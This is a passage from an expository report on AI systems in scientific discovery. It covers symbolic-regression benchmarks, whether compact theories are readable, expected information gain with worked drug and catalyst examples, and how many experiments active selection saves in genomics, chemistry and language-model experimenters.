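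On average, the models recovered the published part of the law 92 percent of the time when all of them could recall the original, and 61 percent when none could. They recovered the complete altered law only 12 or 13 percent of the time in both cases, so recall helped with the published part but hardly at all with the altered part. The best model, GPT-6, recovered 42 percent of the complete laws, and 39 percent where no model could recall the original.

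*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) generates 80 artificial systems from private random seeds, so no training text contains their equations. An AI agent runs simulated experiments within a budget and proposes equations, and a standard program fits the constants. Tests of the final equations cover conditions outside the usual range, new interventions and much longer runs. For systems without randomness, the equations pass if their error stays below a tenth of the system's variation. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.

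On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while nine older methods, including PySR and versions of SINDy, solved 14 between them. The older methods could not choose their own experiments, though they received up to three sets of data for each system. On the 16 systems that did not change over time, the older methods solved 10 and the two leading models solved 9 each, so an evolutionary search may still be good enough for a relation like Kepler's.

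In 55 percent of the agents' failed investigations, the data they had collected were enough to fit the true equations once somebody supplied their form. In most failures, then, the agents had chosen adequate experiments but had not thought of the right equation. Some agents also revised their equations in ways that fit their own data better but made predictions worse. In one simulated ecosystem, an agent running on DeepSeek's model cut the error on its own data by 76 percent, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126 because one of the new terms could grow without limit.

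### From compact to readable

Bengio and colleagues argue that a preference for compact theories will make Scientist AI's explanations understandable. The prior favours short descriptions, and limited computing power favours theories that can make predictions with little computation. Both should lead the system to theories like those scientists write, with a few causes for each effect and approximations that work within one field. For example, the equations of quantum physics take too much computation to be useful for a large molecule, so the system would rely on the approximate rules of chemistry. People could read these theories and object to them.

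The claim covers the theories but not every answer. Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine's quick answers to stay mostly opaque. They compare the machine to a physicist who knows fluid dynamics but judges a real stream by intuition. A user who wanted reasons would have to ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

Even for the theories, a short description can be unreadable. A compressed file is shorter than the original text, but nobody can read it. A short description helps only if it is in a language the reader knows. Cranmer notes that a dilogarithm, which is common in particle physics, would look bizarre to someone who studies fluids, so PySR lets users define complexity themselves. The Bayesian machine scientist bases its measure of simplicity on formulas that people have already written. In both cases, much of the readability comes from the human vocabulary rather than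 the length penalty. Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI will give its explanations in a form people can interpret, but that is an extra requirement, and it may conflict with compactness if the system finds useful concepts that have no human name.

A readable formula can also be false. Bode's law gives the orbital radii of the planets as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars and so on, with a gap at 3 for the asteroids. It predicts 19.6 for Uranus, close to the true 19.2, but 38.8 for Neptune, where the true value is 30.1. Bode's law is among Cranmer's nine test formulas, and PySR found it in all five runs. PySR passed that test, but it cannot distinguish Kepler's law, which follows from gravity, from Bode's law, which seems to be largely a coincidence.

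Checking the fit more carefully does not reliably identify valid formulas. Huang and colleagues gave formulas one score for how well they predicted new data and another for whether they met scientific requirements drawn from the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid only 53.6 percent of the time, counting ties in validity as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

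Noise makes things worse. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, showed that above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. For large data sets, that level is at most about:

√( V × N / (2Δ + (k − 1) log N) )

V is the variance of the true formula's values over the range measured, N is the number of measurements, and k is the number of constants in the true formula. Δ is the extra length needed to state the true formula rather than a trivial one, such as "y is constant". Above this noise level, the trivial formula gives the shorter description of the data, so choosing the most compact description selects the wrong formula. Quadrupling the number of measurements roughly doubles the noise that the search can tolerate. Even well above the threshold, the trivial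 formula's predictions are about as accurate as the noise allows, so a reader can't tell from their accuracy that the formula is false.

Different formulas can also pass the same tests. Of the 230 successful solutions in the study by Ji and colleagues, 224 had different terms from the true equations. Some may be the same law in another form, but 25 had a different number of hidden variables. In one simulated ecosystem, two populations lived on two hidden resources. GPT-6 Astra's equations predicted the populations well enough to pass tests on new interventions, but they were wrong about which population used up which resource. A biologist who relied on them would have misunderstood how the ecosystem worked.

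A posterior over formulas would keep the rival explanations but make the result harder to read. The best predictions come from averaging over many formulas, and an average of fifty formulas is not readable even if each formula is. PySR's users face a smaller version of this problem because they have to choose which formula they want from its list, as *Machine Learning-Based Analytical Expressions for Gray-Body Factors* (2025) notes. Scientist AI could show people its leading theories while answering questions from the average, but then no single theory shown would fully explain the answer.

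Some phenomena may have no short law. Nobody has found a compact formula that does what AlphaFold's large neural network does for protein structures. Bengio and colleagues say a theory could, as a last resort, include a learned predictor with all its parameters, but they expect the prior to favour breaking the problem into many small mechanisms, each with only a few variables. These would be easier to inspect than one huge network, although a person might understand every mechanism and still not see what thousands of them do together. The benchmarks provide little evidence of how often short equations can describe natural phenomena, because their designers start with equations that are short enough to find. Unsatz, for instance, allows at most 16 fitted constants in a solution.

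## Scoring an experiment by what it should teach

Some experiments distinguish between competing theories much better than others. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, proposed a way to score experiments on this in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He derived the score from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians now call it expected information gain (EIG). It suits a predictor without goals because nobody has to say which theory they want to be true.

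### Two forms of the same score

Suppose a new drug kills bacteria, and there are three theories of how it does so. It may break the cell wall (probability 0.5), stop the cell from making proteins (0.3) or damage its DNA (0.2). Researchers can run only one of three experiments. Experiment A uses a dye that lights up broken cell walls. Experiment B gives the drug to a strain that is unusually good at repairing its DNA, and the result is positive if the bacteria die anyway. Experiment C uses a faulty instrument that reads positive half the time, whatever the drug does.

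| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if the drug breaks the wall | If it stops proteins | If it damages DNA | Overall chance of a positive result | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

EIG is the average amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the theories. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

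entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the theories' probabilities. Entropy is zero when one theory is certain, and it is 1.485 bits for the three theories of the drug. A positive result in experiment A would change the probabilities to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.566 bits. A negative result would change them to 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36, with an entropy of 1.343 bits. The two results are equally likely, so the average entropy after the experiment is 0.954 bits, and the EIG is 1.485 − 0.954 = 0.531 bits.

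The same number measures how much better someone could predict the result if they knew which theory was true. Without that knowledge, the result of experiment A is a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knew the true theory would still face a one in ten chance of a surprise, which is 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The difference is again 0.531 bits. In this form, EIG is the mutual information between theory and result:

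EIG = average of log₂ ( P(result given the theory) / P(result) )

The average covers every pair of theory and result, weighted by how likely each pair is. This form is often more practical because it requires only predictions of results, which are usually much simpler than theories.

Experiment C shows why it would be a mistake to choose the experiment with the least predictable result. Its result is exactly as hard to predict as experiment A's, but all of the uncertainty is noise, so knowing the true theory would not reduce it. C is therefore not worth doing, whereas experiment B is, even though its result is easier to predict.

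EIG is an average, and a single result can reduce entropy by much less. The ethanol flask in the yeast example had an EIG of 0.44 bits, but if the culture grows, entropy falls by only 0.04 bits, because a fairly confident belief in one theory is replaced by an almost equally confident belief in the other. Scoring the same result by how far it moves the probabilities gives 1.27 bits. The two measures can differ for individual results, but they have the same average over all possible results.

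### What people still have to decide

EIG ranks experiments only after somebody decides what they want to learn about. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that this can be almost any quantity, such as one part of a theory or a future prediction. Suppose the researchers care only whether the drug damages DNA, because such a drug might cause cancer in patients. For this narrower question, experiment A has an EIG of 0.13 bits, while experiment B still has 0.36. The ranking has reversed, although the theories and their probabilities are the same.

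Experiments also differ in cost. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) suggests dividing the information gain by the cost. If experiment A cost twice as much as experiment B, A would provide 0.27 bits per unit of cost and B would provide 0.36, so B would be better value.

Standard decision theory advises scientists to choose the experiment with the highest expected usefulness, but they often can't say how useful a result would be. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), José Bernardo showed that choosing the experiment with the highest EIG is a special case of this advice, in which only knowledge counts as useful.

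### Why EIG is expensive to calculate

EIG is easy to calculate by hand for three theories and two possible results. A realistic problem may have more theories than anyone can list, and an experiment's result may be a growth curve or a microscope image. The calculation then needs one average inside another. The outer average covers theories and the results they might produce. For each result, an inner average over all the theories gives P(result), the overall probability of seeing it.

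Nested Monte Carlo estimates both averages from random samples. A program draws a theory, simulates a result, then draws a fresh set of theories to estimate how probable that result was overall. With 1,000 outer draws and 1,000 inner draws for each, scoring one experiment takes a million probability calculations, and the program must repeat them for every candidate experiment.

The estimates are also too high on average, because the logarithm of a noisy average tends to be too low, and the formula subtracts it. For experiment A, a single inner draw gives an average estimate of 1.27 bits, which is more than any yes-or-no result can convey. Ten inner draws give an average of 0.58 bits, compared with the true value of 0.53. To make an estimate ten times as accurate, ordinary sampling needs about 100 times as much computing, and nested sampling needs about 1,000 times as much. *Modern Bayesian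 Experimental Design* describes a method that removes the bias and makes the error shrink as fast as in ordinary sampling. It starts from a crude estimate and adds a randomly chosen correction, calculated by comparing a larger inner sample with smaller ones.

A program can also learn the inner average once instead of estimating it afresh for every result. It fits an approximation of P(result) to simulated results, then uses it throughout the outer average. The numbers of calculations for the two steps now add instead of multiplying, so the million calculations might become a few thousand. An imperfect approximation of P(result) always makes the EIG estimate too high. For example, if the program put the chance of a positive result in experiment A at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be 0.56 bits. A similar method approximates each theory's probability given the result, and its errors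 always make the estimate too low. Statisticians call these two estimates variational bounds, and the true EIG must lie between them. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) introduced four estimators of this general type.

A computer that searches for the experiment with the highest upper bound on its score may choose one whose bound is high only because the approximation is bad there. With a lower bound, the true score is always at least as high as the bound, so Rainforth and colleagues recommend improving the approximation and the experiment together by raising a lower bound.

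Some scientific models can simulate a result but cannot calculate its probability. In that case, a neural network can learn the ratio in the EIG formula from examples. The network learns to tell whether a theory is paired with a result it produced or with one from elsewhere. If an experiment's results provide no information about the theories, as in experiment C, the network can only guess, and the estimated EIG is zero.

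These methods have made EIG practical for many more problems, but *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still describes it as often intractable and its nested estimates as biased and noisy.

### The experiment generator in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose to train a neural network that looks at the description of an experiment and estimates its EIG directly. Scientist AI would produce the training examples itself, in three steps:

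1. The current experiment generator, set to explore more widely than usual, proposes an experiment.
2. The world model draws a relevant theory from the posterior.
3. The inference machine draws a result, on the assumption that the theory is true and that somebody performs the experiment.

Scientist AI then calculates the logarithm of P(result given the theory) / P(result), and the estimator learns to predict that number from the experiment alone. Jain and colleagues had earlier written down a version of this with a squared penalty:

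penalty = (estimate − log₂ ( P(result given the theory) / P(result) ))²

The average squared penalty is smallest when the estimate equals the mean of its targets, which here is the EIG. For experiment A, nine draws in ten agree with the theory's prediction and give log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. One in ten contradicts it and gives log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. The mean is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. A network that sees enough examples will converge on this value, although no single example contains it. It may not need several examples of the same experiment, because it can generalise from similar ones.

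Finally, the estimator's output becomes the score for training a GFlowNet to sample experiments. If the GFlowNet sampled experiments A, B and C in exact proportion to their EIG, it would choose A 60 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C never. Its average gain would be 0.46 bits, less than the 0.53 from choosing A every time, but the variety of experiments would protect against errors in the scores, as variety does with molecules. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* also lets the experimenter use a probability distribution over experiments instead of a single one.

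The training uses only imagined experiments, so nobody has to run a laboratory experiment until the generator has made its suggestions. Every quantity in the recipe is either a sample or a probability from the predictor, which makes the claim that predictions can replace an experimenting agent more concrete. But the quality of the suggestions depends on those predictions, because the estimator will learn the wrong score for an experiment if the world model is badly wrong about what it would show.

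Bengio and colleagues propose this scheme but report no results from it. Zhang, Pandey and Cherkasov (2025), in *Why Pool When You Can Flow?*, built something close to the last step. Their "theories" were versions of a neural network that predicted which molecules would bind to JAK2, a protein involved in some blood disorders. Their "experiments" were docking calculations, which simulate how well a molecule fits a protein. A GFlowNet generated molecules on which the versions' predictions differed, docking software labelled them, and the network trained on the new labels.

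The usual method scores every molecule in a library and picks the most informative. It reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and missed binders) of 0.32 after scoring molecules 12.2 million times. The GFlowNet reached 0.30 after 1.74 million, so it took less work to choose experiments. However, it needed 14 rounds of docking instead of seven, which could outweigh that benefit in a laboratory where a round takes weeks.

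Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the information score by four measures of whether a molecule resembled a practical drug. Without these measures, the generator might propose molecules that nobody could make, but with them it is no longer optimized for information alone. The work also tests the sampling method more than it tests Scientist AI, because a version of a neural network is not a theory that a scientist could read.

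### Looking for the best candidate instead

Many laboratories want a better catalyst or a stronger drug more than they want to know which theory is true. Bayesian optimisation is the usual method for finding one in few trials. A model predicts how well each untested candidate will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition rule turns the predictions into scores, the laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score, and the model updates. One of the oldest acquisition rules is expected improvement:

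expected improvement = average of (result − best result so far), counting negative values as zero

EIG can also serve as an acquisition rule, and it sometimes leads to a different choice. Suppose the best catalyst so far converts 60 percent of a raw material into the desired product. Two theories are equally likely. One is that a catalyst's performance depends on the size of its metal particles, and the other is that it depends on the material that supports them. Measurements are accurate enough to distinguish the predicted yields.

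| Catalyst | Yield if particle size matters | Yield if the support matters | Expected improvement | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 70% | 10 points | 0 bits |
| Q | 20% | 50% | 0 points | 1 bit |
| R | 90% | 40% | 15 points | 1 bit |

If only P and Q are available, expected improvement selects P, which is certain to beat the record, but testing it will teach us nothing about the theories. EIG selects Q, which will be a poor catalyst under either theory but will show which one is true. If R is also available, expected improvement selects it, and its EIG equals Q's. The two rules often agree in this way, because a candidate that might be excellent is often one for which the theories make different predictions.

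Jain and colleagues describe how Bayesian optimisation can also maximise information, provided the information is about which candidate is best. In the example, R is the best catalyst if particle size matters, and P is the best if the support does. Testing Q would therefore reveal the best catalyst even though it can't be Q, and an information rule of this type, such as entropy search, would give Q the full 1 bit. So a score in bits doesn't guarantee that a search is free of practical aims, because the question itself can contain one, as it does when someone asks which catalyst has the highest yield.

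### Measuring disagreement directly

There is a simpler way to find experiments that separate theories, which is to choose one where their predictions are far apart. The statisticians G. E. P. Box and W. J. Hill published a rule of this kind in 1967. It compares the theories in pairs, and a pair counts for more if both theories are probable. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, proved that the rule is equivalent to a weighted variance when every prediction has the same bell-shaped measurement error:

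score = p₁(m₁ − μ)² + p₂(m₂ − μ)² + …

Here m₁ is the measurement that the first theory predicts, p₁ is that theory's probability, and μ is the probability-weighted average of all the predictions. Suppose the figures for the three drug experiments were predicted measurements, such as the share of bacteria that light up or die. Experiment A would score 0.16, experiment B 0.10 and experiment C zero, which is the same ranking that EIG gives. The score can also be split into contributions from each pair of theories. For experiment A, 60 percent comes from the contrast between wall damage and protein blocking, 40 percent from the contrast between wall damage and DNA damage, and nothing from the remaining pair. This breakdown shows the person approving the experiment which theories it would help tell apart.

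Variance and EIG rank experiments in the same order when the predictions differ by little compared with the measurement error. They can disagree when the differences are large, because once two theories are easy to tell apart, moving their predictions further apart can raise the variance but adds almost no information. Suppose three theories are equally likely and the measurement error is about 1. One experiment has predicted results of 0, 0 and 100, and another has 0, 40 and 80. The first has the higher variance because 100 is so far from the other predictions. The second has the higher EIG because it would identify the true theory whichever it was, while the first cannot separate the two theories that predict 0.

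Unequal measurement errors can also make the variance rule and the full Box–Hill rule select different experiments. In Guo's simulations, the two rules agreed 81 percent of the time when the errors varied slightly but only 26 percent of the time when they varied greatly.

One of Guo's experiments is about why a machine-learning program succeeds. The program learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with two planted shortcuts, which were extra signals that revealed the answer without the digit itself. The six possible mechanisms for its success differed in how much the digits and each shortcut contributed. Each selection rule could choose among seven tests, such as removing a shortcut or scrambling the image, and was given the program's accuracy after each one. All the rules started from the same estimate of the mechanism, which was right 41 percent of the time.

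| How the rule chooses the next test | Right after 1 test | After 2 tests | After 4 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected accuracy | 62.0% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| At random | 82.9% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Leading theory against the average of the rest | 80.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Variance (MechVar) | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
| EIG | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing the test with the highest expected benchmark score was worse than choosing at random. This is probably because a program scores well when a test leaves its useful signals intact, and many mechanisms then predict similar accuracy. An AI system that runs experiments to raise a benchmark score could therefore get many good results without learning why its methods work. Testing the favourite theory against the rest was also slightly worse than choosing at random for the first test, but it soon caught up.

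The gap between EIG and variance could be due to chance. In Guo's main evaluation, a simulation with noisy forecasts of each test's result, EIG identified the mechanism 94.1 percent of the time and variance 94.3 percent. Variance takes much less computation. With 100 mechanisms and 200 tests, it took about 10 microseconds, while EIG took 58 milliseconds. This difference doesn't matter when a laboratory experiment lasts a day, but it could matter for a system that has to score millions of possible experiments.

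Guo supplied the lists of mechanisms and tests, and the true mechanism was always listed. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) made the task harder by having a language model propose the theories, which were about altered laws of physics in simulated laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, both now old, suggested up to five equations at a time. Explicit code then searched 2,048 possible measurements for those where the equations' predictions differed most. A scaffold around a predictor would divide the work in the same way, although these equations were the model's guesses, not samples from a true posterior.

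The whole procedure needed far fewer measurements than letting the model investigate freely, partly because the code limited how many the model could request at once. But choosing measurements by disagreement was not clearly better than choosing them at random. On the medium-difficulty problems, when the models could also run their own analysis code, each of two disagreement rules recovered 10 of 24 laws with GPT-4.1, while random choice recovered 11. With GPT-4.1-mini, each rule recovered 10 and random choice recovered 9. The disagreement rules did produce equations with smaller prediction errors.

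All the versions began with the same structured measurements and automatic analysis, so much of the progress may have come before any rule was used to choose a measurement. The quality of the candidate equations also matters. If all five have the wrong form, the measurement that best distinguishes between them may not be the one that would suggest the right form.

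## How many experiments active selection saves

Active selection is worth using only if it saves experiments, time or money compared with a simpler way of choosing experiments. Researchers often express the saving as an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments the simpler method needs to reach a target divided by the number active selection needs. If a laboratory would need to test 120 randomly chosen catalysts to find a good enough one, and active selection finds one in 20 tests, the factor is 120/20 = 6.

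### Choosing yeast experiments by expected cost

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) used a real laboratory robot to make such a comparison. Each yeast strain lacked one gene and so could not complete a chain of reactions that makes certain amino acids, which meant it could not grow without extra nutrients. The robot had to work out which reaction the missing gene was responsible for. In each experiment, it gave a strain one or two chemicals and checked whether the yeast grew.

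With eight strains and nine chemicals, there were 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, so the team allowed five rounds, or about ten days. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, gives the rule that the robot used to choose. It picks the experiment with the lowest value of:

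expected cost = C + M × (p × J₁ + (1 − p) × J₂)

C is the cost of the experiment, M is the average cost of the other experiments, and p is the probability that the yeast will grow. J₁ estimates how many more experiments the robot will need if the yeast grows, and J₂ estimates how many it will need if the yeast does not. With n equally likely hypotheses left, the estimate is log₂ n, rounded up, because a good yes-or-no test rules out half of them.

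Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses, and other experiments cost 100 on average. Experiment X costs 10 and shows whether one particular hypothesis is true. Three times in four it isn't, which leaves three hypotheses and about two more experiments, so the expected total cost is 10 + 100 × ¾ × 2 = 160. Experiment Y costs 20 and always leaves two hypotheses, which takes one more experiment to settle, so its expected total cost is 20 + 100 = 120. The rule picks Y, although X costs less to run.

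In the laboratory, this rule cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The hundredfold saving largely reflects the chemicals' relative prices, which ranged from 10 to 9,375. A random choice included the most expensive chemical a fifth of the time. If the price of a pair is the sum of its two chemicals' prices, excluding that chemical would have cut the average price of a random experiment by 87 percent. The threefold saving over always choosing the cheapest experiment is therefore a better measure of what the selection rule contributed.

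Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task. According to the original paper, as quoted by Craven, the best of them and the robot did not differ significantly in how many rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy.

### Genes and drug combinations

The human genome has nearly 20,000 genes, which form roughly 200 million pairs, far too many to test. In a gene-perturbation screen, researchers disable or alter some genes and measure how cells respond. To compare rules for choosing experiments without running new ones, they can take a finished screen, hide its results and reveal only those each rule selects.

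*GeneDisco* (2021) tested nine selection rules with six batch sizes on four screens. When batches were small, choosing genes at random or choosing genes unlike each other did relatively well at improving the model's predictions, compared with rules based on uncertainty. But these two approaches found fewer hits, defined as the 5 percent of genes with the largest effects. The same rule could therefore suit a laboratory that wants a good model but not one that wants a drug target, or the reverse.

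*Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on eight screens. In a screen for genes that affect how easily immune cells kill leukaemia cells, the best method found 13.0 percent of the hits, random choice found 11.7 percent, and several methods did worse than random. The team's own method, which had the best average rank over the eight screens, found 12.5 percent in that screen.

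The gains were larger on screens where hits clustered. Active selection usually works by finding one hit and then testing similar candidates, so it needs similar candidates to give similar results. Zhang and colleagues measured clustering by taking each hit's ten nearest neighbours and dividing their hit rate by the overall rate. The ratio ranged from 0.83 to 6.27 across the screens. They then rearranged the results of 17,660 candidates in a simulation. When the hits were scattered almost at random, the methods performed about as well as chance, and several improved as the hits became more clustered.

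"Similar" here depends on how the model describes a gene, so genes that form no clusters under a poor description might form them under a better one. Some newer methods, such as IterPert, use several kinds of prior biological knowledge to improve predictions. But weak results still appear. In *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026), the methods measured roughly 40 to 50 percent of the available perturbations, and on one task only one method significantly beat chance on one of the measures.

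Drug combinations look more promising. *Predicting the Effects of Drug Combinations Using Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* reports a simulated search in which guided selection found effective pairs at three times the rate of random choice. In laboratory experiments, BATCHIE, another system for choosing drug combinations, led researchers to potent combinations against Ewing sarcoma, a childhood cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Machine Learning Model “BATCHIE” Helps Discover Effective Drug Combinations* adds that on existing data sets, BATCHIE would have avoided hundreds of thousands of experiments. That number isn't an acceleration factor, because a random sample of the same size would have avoided just as many. To judge the saving, we would need to know how many good combinations BATCHIE would have missed.

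### Chemistry and materials

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) contains six searches built from published laboratory studies, two each in biology, chemistry and materials science. Five replay the recorded measurements, and one uses a model of catalyst performance from the original study. An AI agent requests tests in batches and sees the results of each batch before choosing the next. To pass, it must find enough hits and deliver a model that ranks untested candidates well.

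The size of each search and its number of hits show how far an agent has to improve on random choice:

| Search | Tests allowed | Hits expected from random choice | Hits needed | Improvement needed | Attempts passed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-cutting enzymes | 384 | 76 | 190 | 2.5 times | 8 |
| Biosensors | 30 | 2.6 | 21 | 8.2 times | 7 |
| Catalysts for making propylene | 60 | 1.1 | 7 | 6.1 times | 6 |
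| Conditions for the Suzuki reaction | 192 | 12 | 32 | 2.7 times | 12 |
| Oxygen-producing catalysts | 192 | 16 | 55 | 3.4 times | 13 |

The sixth search, for magnetic alloys, is scored on how well the agent covers two separate groups of good alloys. Only 5 of 30 attempts passed. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, passed 72 percent of its attempts across the six searches, and an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67 percent.

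Random choice is much easier to beat than a chemist who has read the literature. By the second round, even the attempts that later failed were finding hits 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random selection. But a fixed rule can also beat random choice. In the alloy search, testing the compositions nearest to a region recommended in the literature finds 39 of the 60 best alloys. In the biosensor search, a rule that ignored every result still found enough hits, although it failed to predict untested ones.

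Bayesian optimisation did not guarantee success either. The protocol from the original propylene study ranked untested catalysts well enough to pass, but it found only about four of the seven hits needed, while Wen and Liu's reference strategy found eight.

### Why acceleration factors are hard to compare

The measured saving can differ several-fold depending on the baseline. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to propose mechanisms, then chooses an experiment for which those mechanisms predict different results. In tests on simulated physical laws, enzyme reactions and gene networks, the strongest rival methods that chose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many to match its results, while language models without its selection method needed 5.2 to 14.4 times as many. Even these figures are shaky, because in another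 analysis in the same paper, the runner-up still fell short on two of the three benchmarks with five times as many experiments.

The savings also depend on how many of the best candidates the search must find. In the simulated drug search, guided selection was three times as fast as random choice, but it had to test half of all pairs to find 95 percent of the best ones. Random choice would need to test about 95 percent of all pairs to find as many, so guided selection was only 1.9 times as efficient at that target. The advantage shrinks late in a search because few hits are left to find.

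Factors also tend to grow with the number of settings (dimensions) in the search. Suppose a material works only if each setting is in the best tenth of its range. Random search needs 10 trials on average for one setting, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. If active selection could tune each setting separately in five trials, it would need 5, 10 and 15 trials, and the factor would rise from 2 to 10 to 67. In practice, the factor grows more slowly because settings interact and a model needs more data to learn about more of them. Still, a method that achieves a factor of 67 with three settings may be no better at choosing experiments than one that achieves a factor of 2 with one setting.

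Noise usually brings the factor closer to 1. If measurement errors are much larger than the differences between candidates, the results provide little guidance on where to look next, and active selection does little better than choosing at random. An error can also make a mediocre candidate look like a success. Repeating measurements helps but uses up the budget, and *GeneDisco* left open how to divide it between repeats and new experiments.

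### Language models as experimenters

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the game Battleship to test whether language models ask informative questions. On each turn, the player either asks a yes-or-no question about the hidden ships or fires at a square. The answers to 18.5 percent of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6 percent of GPT-4o's could not provide any new information.

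The remedy was a scaffold in which the language model proposed several questions and code turned each one into a short program. The scaffold ran these programs on many sampled layouts that fitted the evidence so far, then picked the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG), normally one that splits the likely layouts in half. This raised EIG by up to 0.227 bits per question and brought the average to 94.2 percent of the maximum possible when some answers are wrong. The scaffold also used the layouts to decide where to fire and when to stop asking. With all three changes, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against human players rose from 8 to 82 percent.

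These models are old, and GPT-5 already matched or beat the average human player without help. Battleship is also easier than science, because code can generate legal layouts freely and the true layout is always among the possibilities. But the experiment shows that a weak model can become a good experimenter when it proposes the options and an explicit calculation chooses among them.

In the results from Kabra and colleagues, Bayesian experimental design did worse when the possibilities were harder to list. On the easiest enzyme problems, where the answer was a standard textbook law, it recovered 78 percent of the laws and LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 56 percent. On the hardest, which went beyond the textbook forms, Bayesian design recovered none and LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 43 percent. On the physical laws, Bayesian design recovered 11 percent, fewer than the 24 percent that PySR recovered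 from data it had not chosen. The quality of the theories behind an information score seems to limit how much the score helps.

When Kabra and colleagues removed selection by disagreement from their system, its performance fell substantially on all three benchmarks. Mandve and Fernando found that selection by disagreement was not clearly better than random choice in their simulated laboratories. Both studies used simulations and older OpenAI models, so neither establishes how much selection would help a current model in a real laboratory.

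It is also unclear how much language models use the results of their experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the results made no difference to the agents tested, which suggests that those agents relied on prior knowledge. But a 2026 study by Wainrib and colleagues found that agents made more discoveries with real results than with prior knowledge alone.

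In benchmarks such as BoxingGym, agents request their own measurements, but most of these benchmarks simulate the responses. Wen and Liu replay laboratory data instead, which makes their results useful here. In the biosensor search, 70 percent of the first batch were hits in attempts that eventually passed, compared with about 9 percent for random choice. The agents had ordered no measurements before that batch, so this lead must have come from prior knowledge and the small starting data set. In the Suzuki search, successful attempts had a higher hit rate than failed ones from the second round onwards, at 29 percent against 13 percent. That looks more like learning from results, although the better agents may simply have known more chemistry from the start.

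### When selection pays

Selection matters most when experiments are expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 18 searches cost 190 dollars in total, about 11 dollars each, so avoiding a single laboratory test could often cover that cost. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and test them all, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In biomedicine, each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer.

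Active selection also depends on how well the model's uncertainty is estimated. Early in a search, there is little data for making that estimate, so a rule that favors uncertain experiments may choose them because the estimates are wrong. Sometimes a rule can safely ignore uncertainty. *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* describes a search through about 99 million molecules for those that a docking program scores highest. Greedy selection, which takes the molecules with the best predicted scores, found many of the top molecules after exploring a small fraction of the library. However, this saved computing time rather than laboratory experiments, and a docking score is much less noisy than a test on living cells.

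Large batches reduce the benefit of selection because the model chooses every experiment in a batch before seeing any of the results. It may also choose near-duplicates. In one attempt at the enzyme search, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 hits, more than the 190 required, but they covered only 142 enzyme families instead of the required 175.

Small batches can make a search take longer. *Efficient discovery of responses of proteins to compounds using active learning* recommends larger batches when setting up a set of experiments is expensive, and smaller ones when setup is quick and cheap. Suppose each experiment takes two days and the equipment can hold 120 at once. Testing 120 random catalysts together takes two days, but testing 20 well-chosen ones one at a time takes 40, so the acceleration factor is 6 but the search lasts 20 times as long. If four batches of ten were enough to find the same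 catalyst, the laboratory would run twice as many experiments as in the sequential search but finish in eight days.

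## Choosing interventions to learn cause and effect

Observation alone cannot answer some questions, however much data a laboratory collects. Suppose biologists measure the activity of three genes, X, Y and Z, in thousands of cells and find that all three rise and fall together. A cell with an active Y will then probably have an active Z. But the measurements may not show how Z would respond to a drug that switches Y off, because Y might drive Z, Z might drive Y, or X might drive both.

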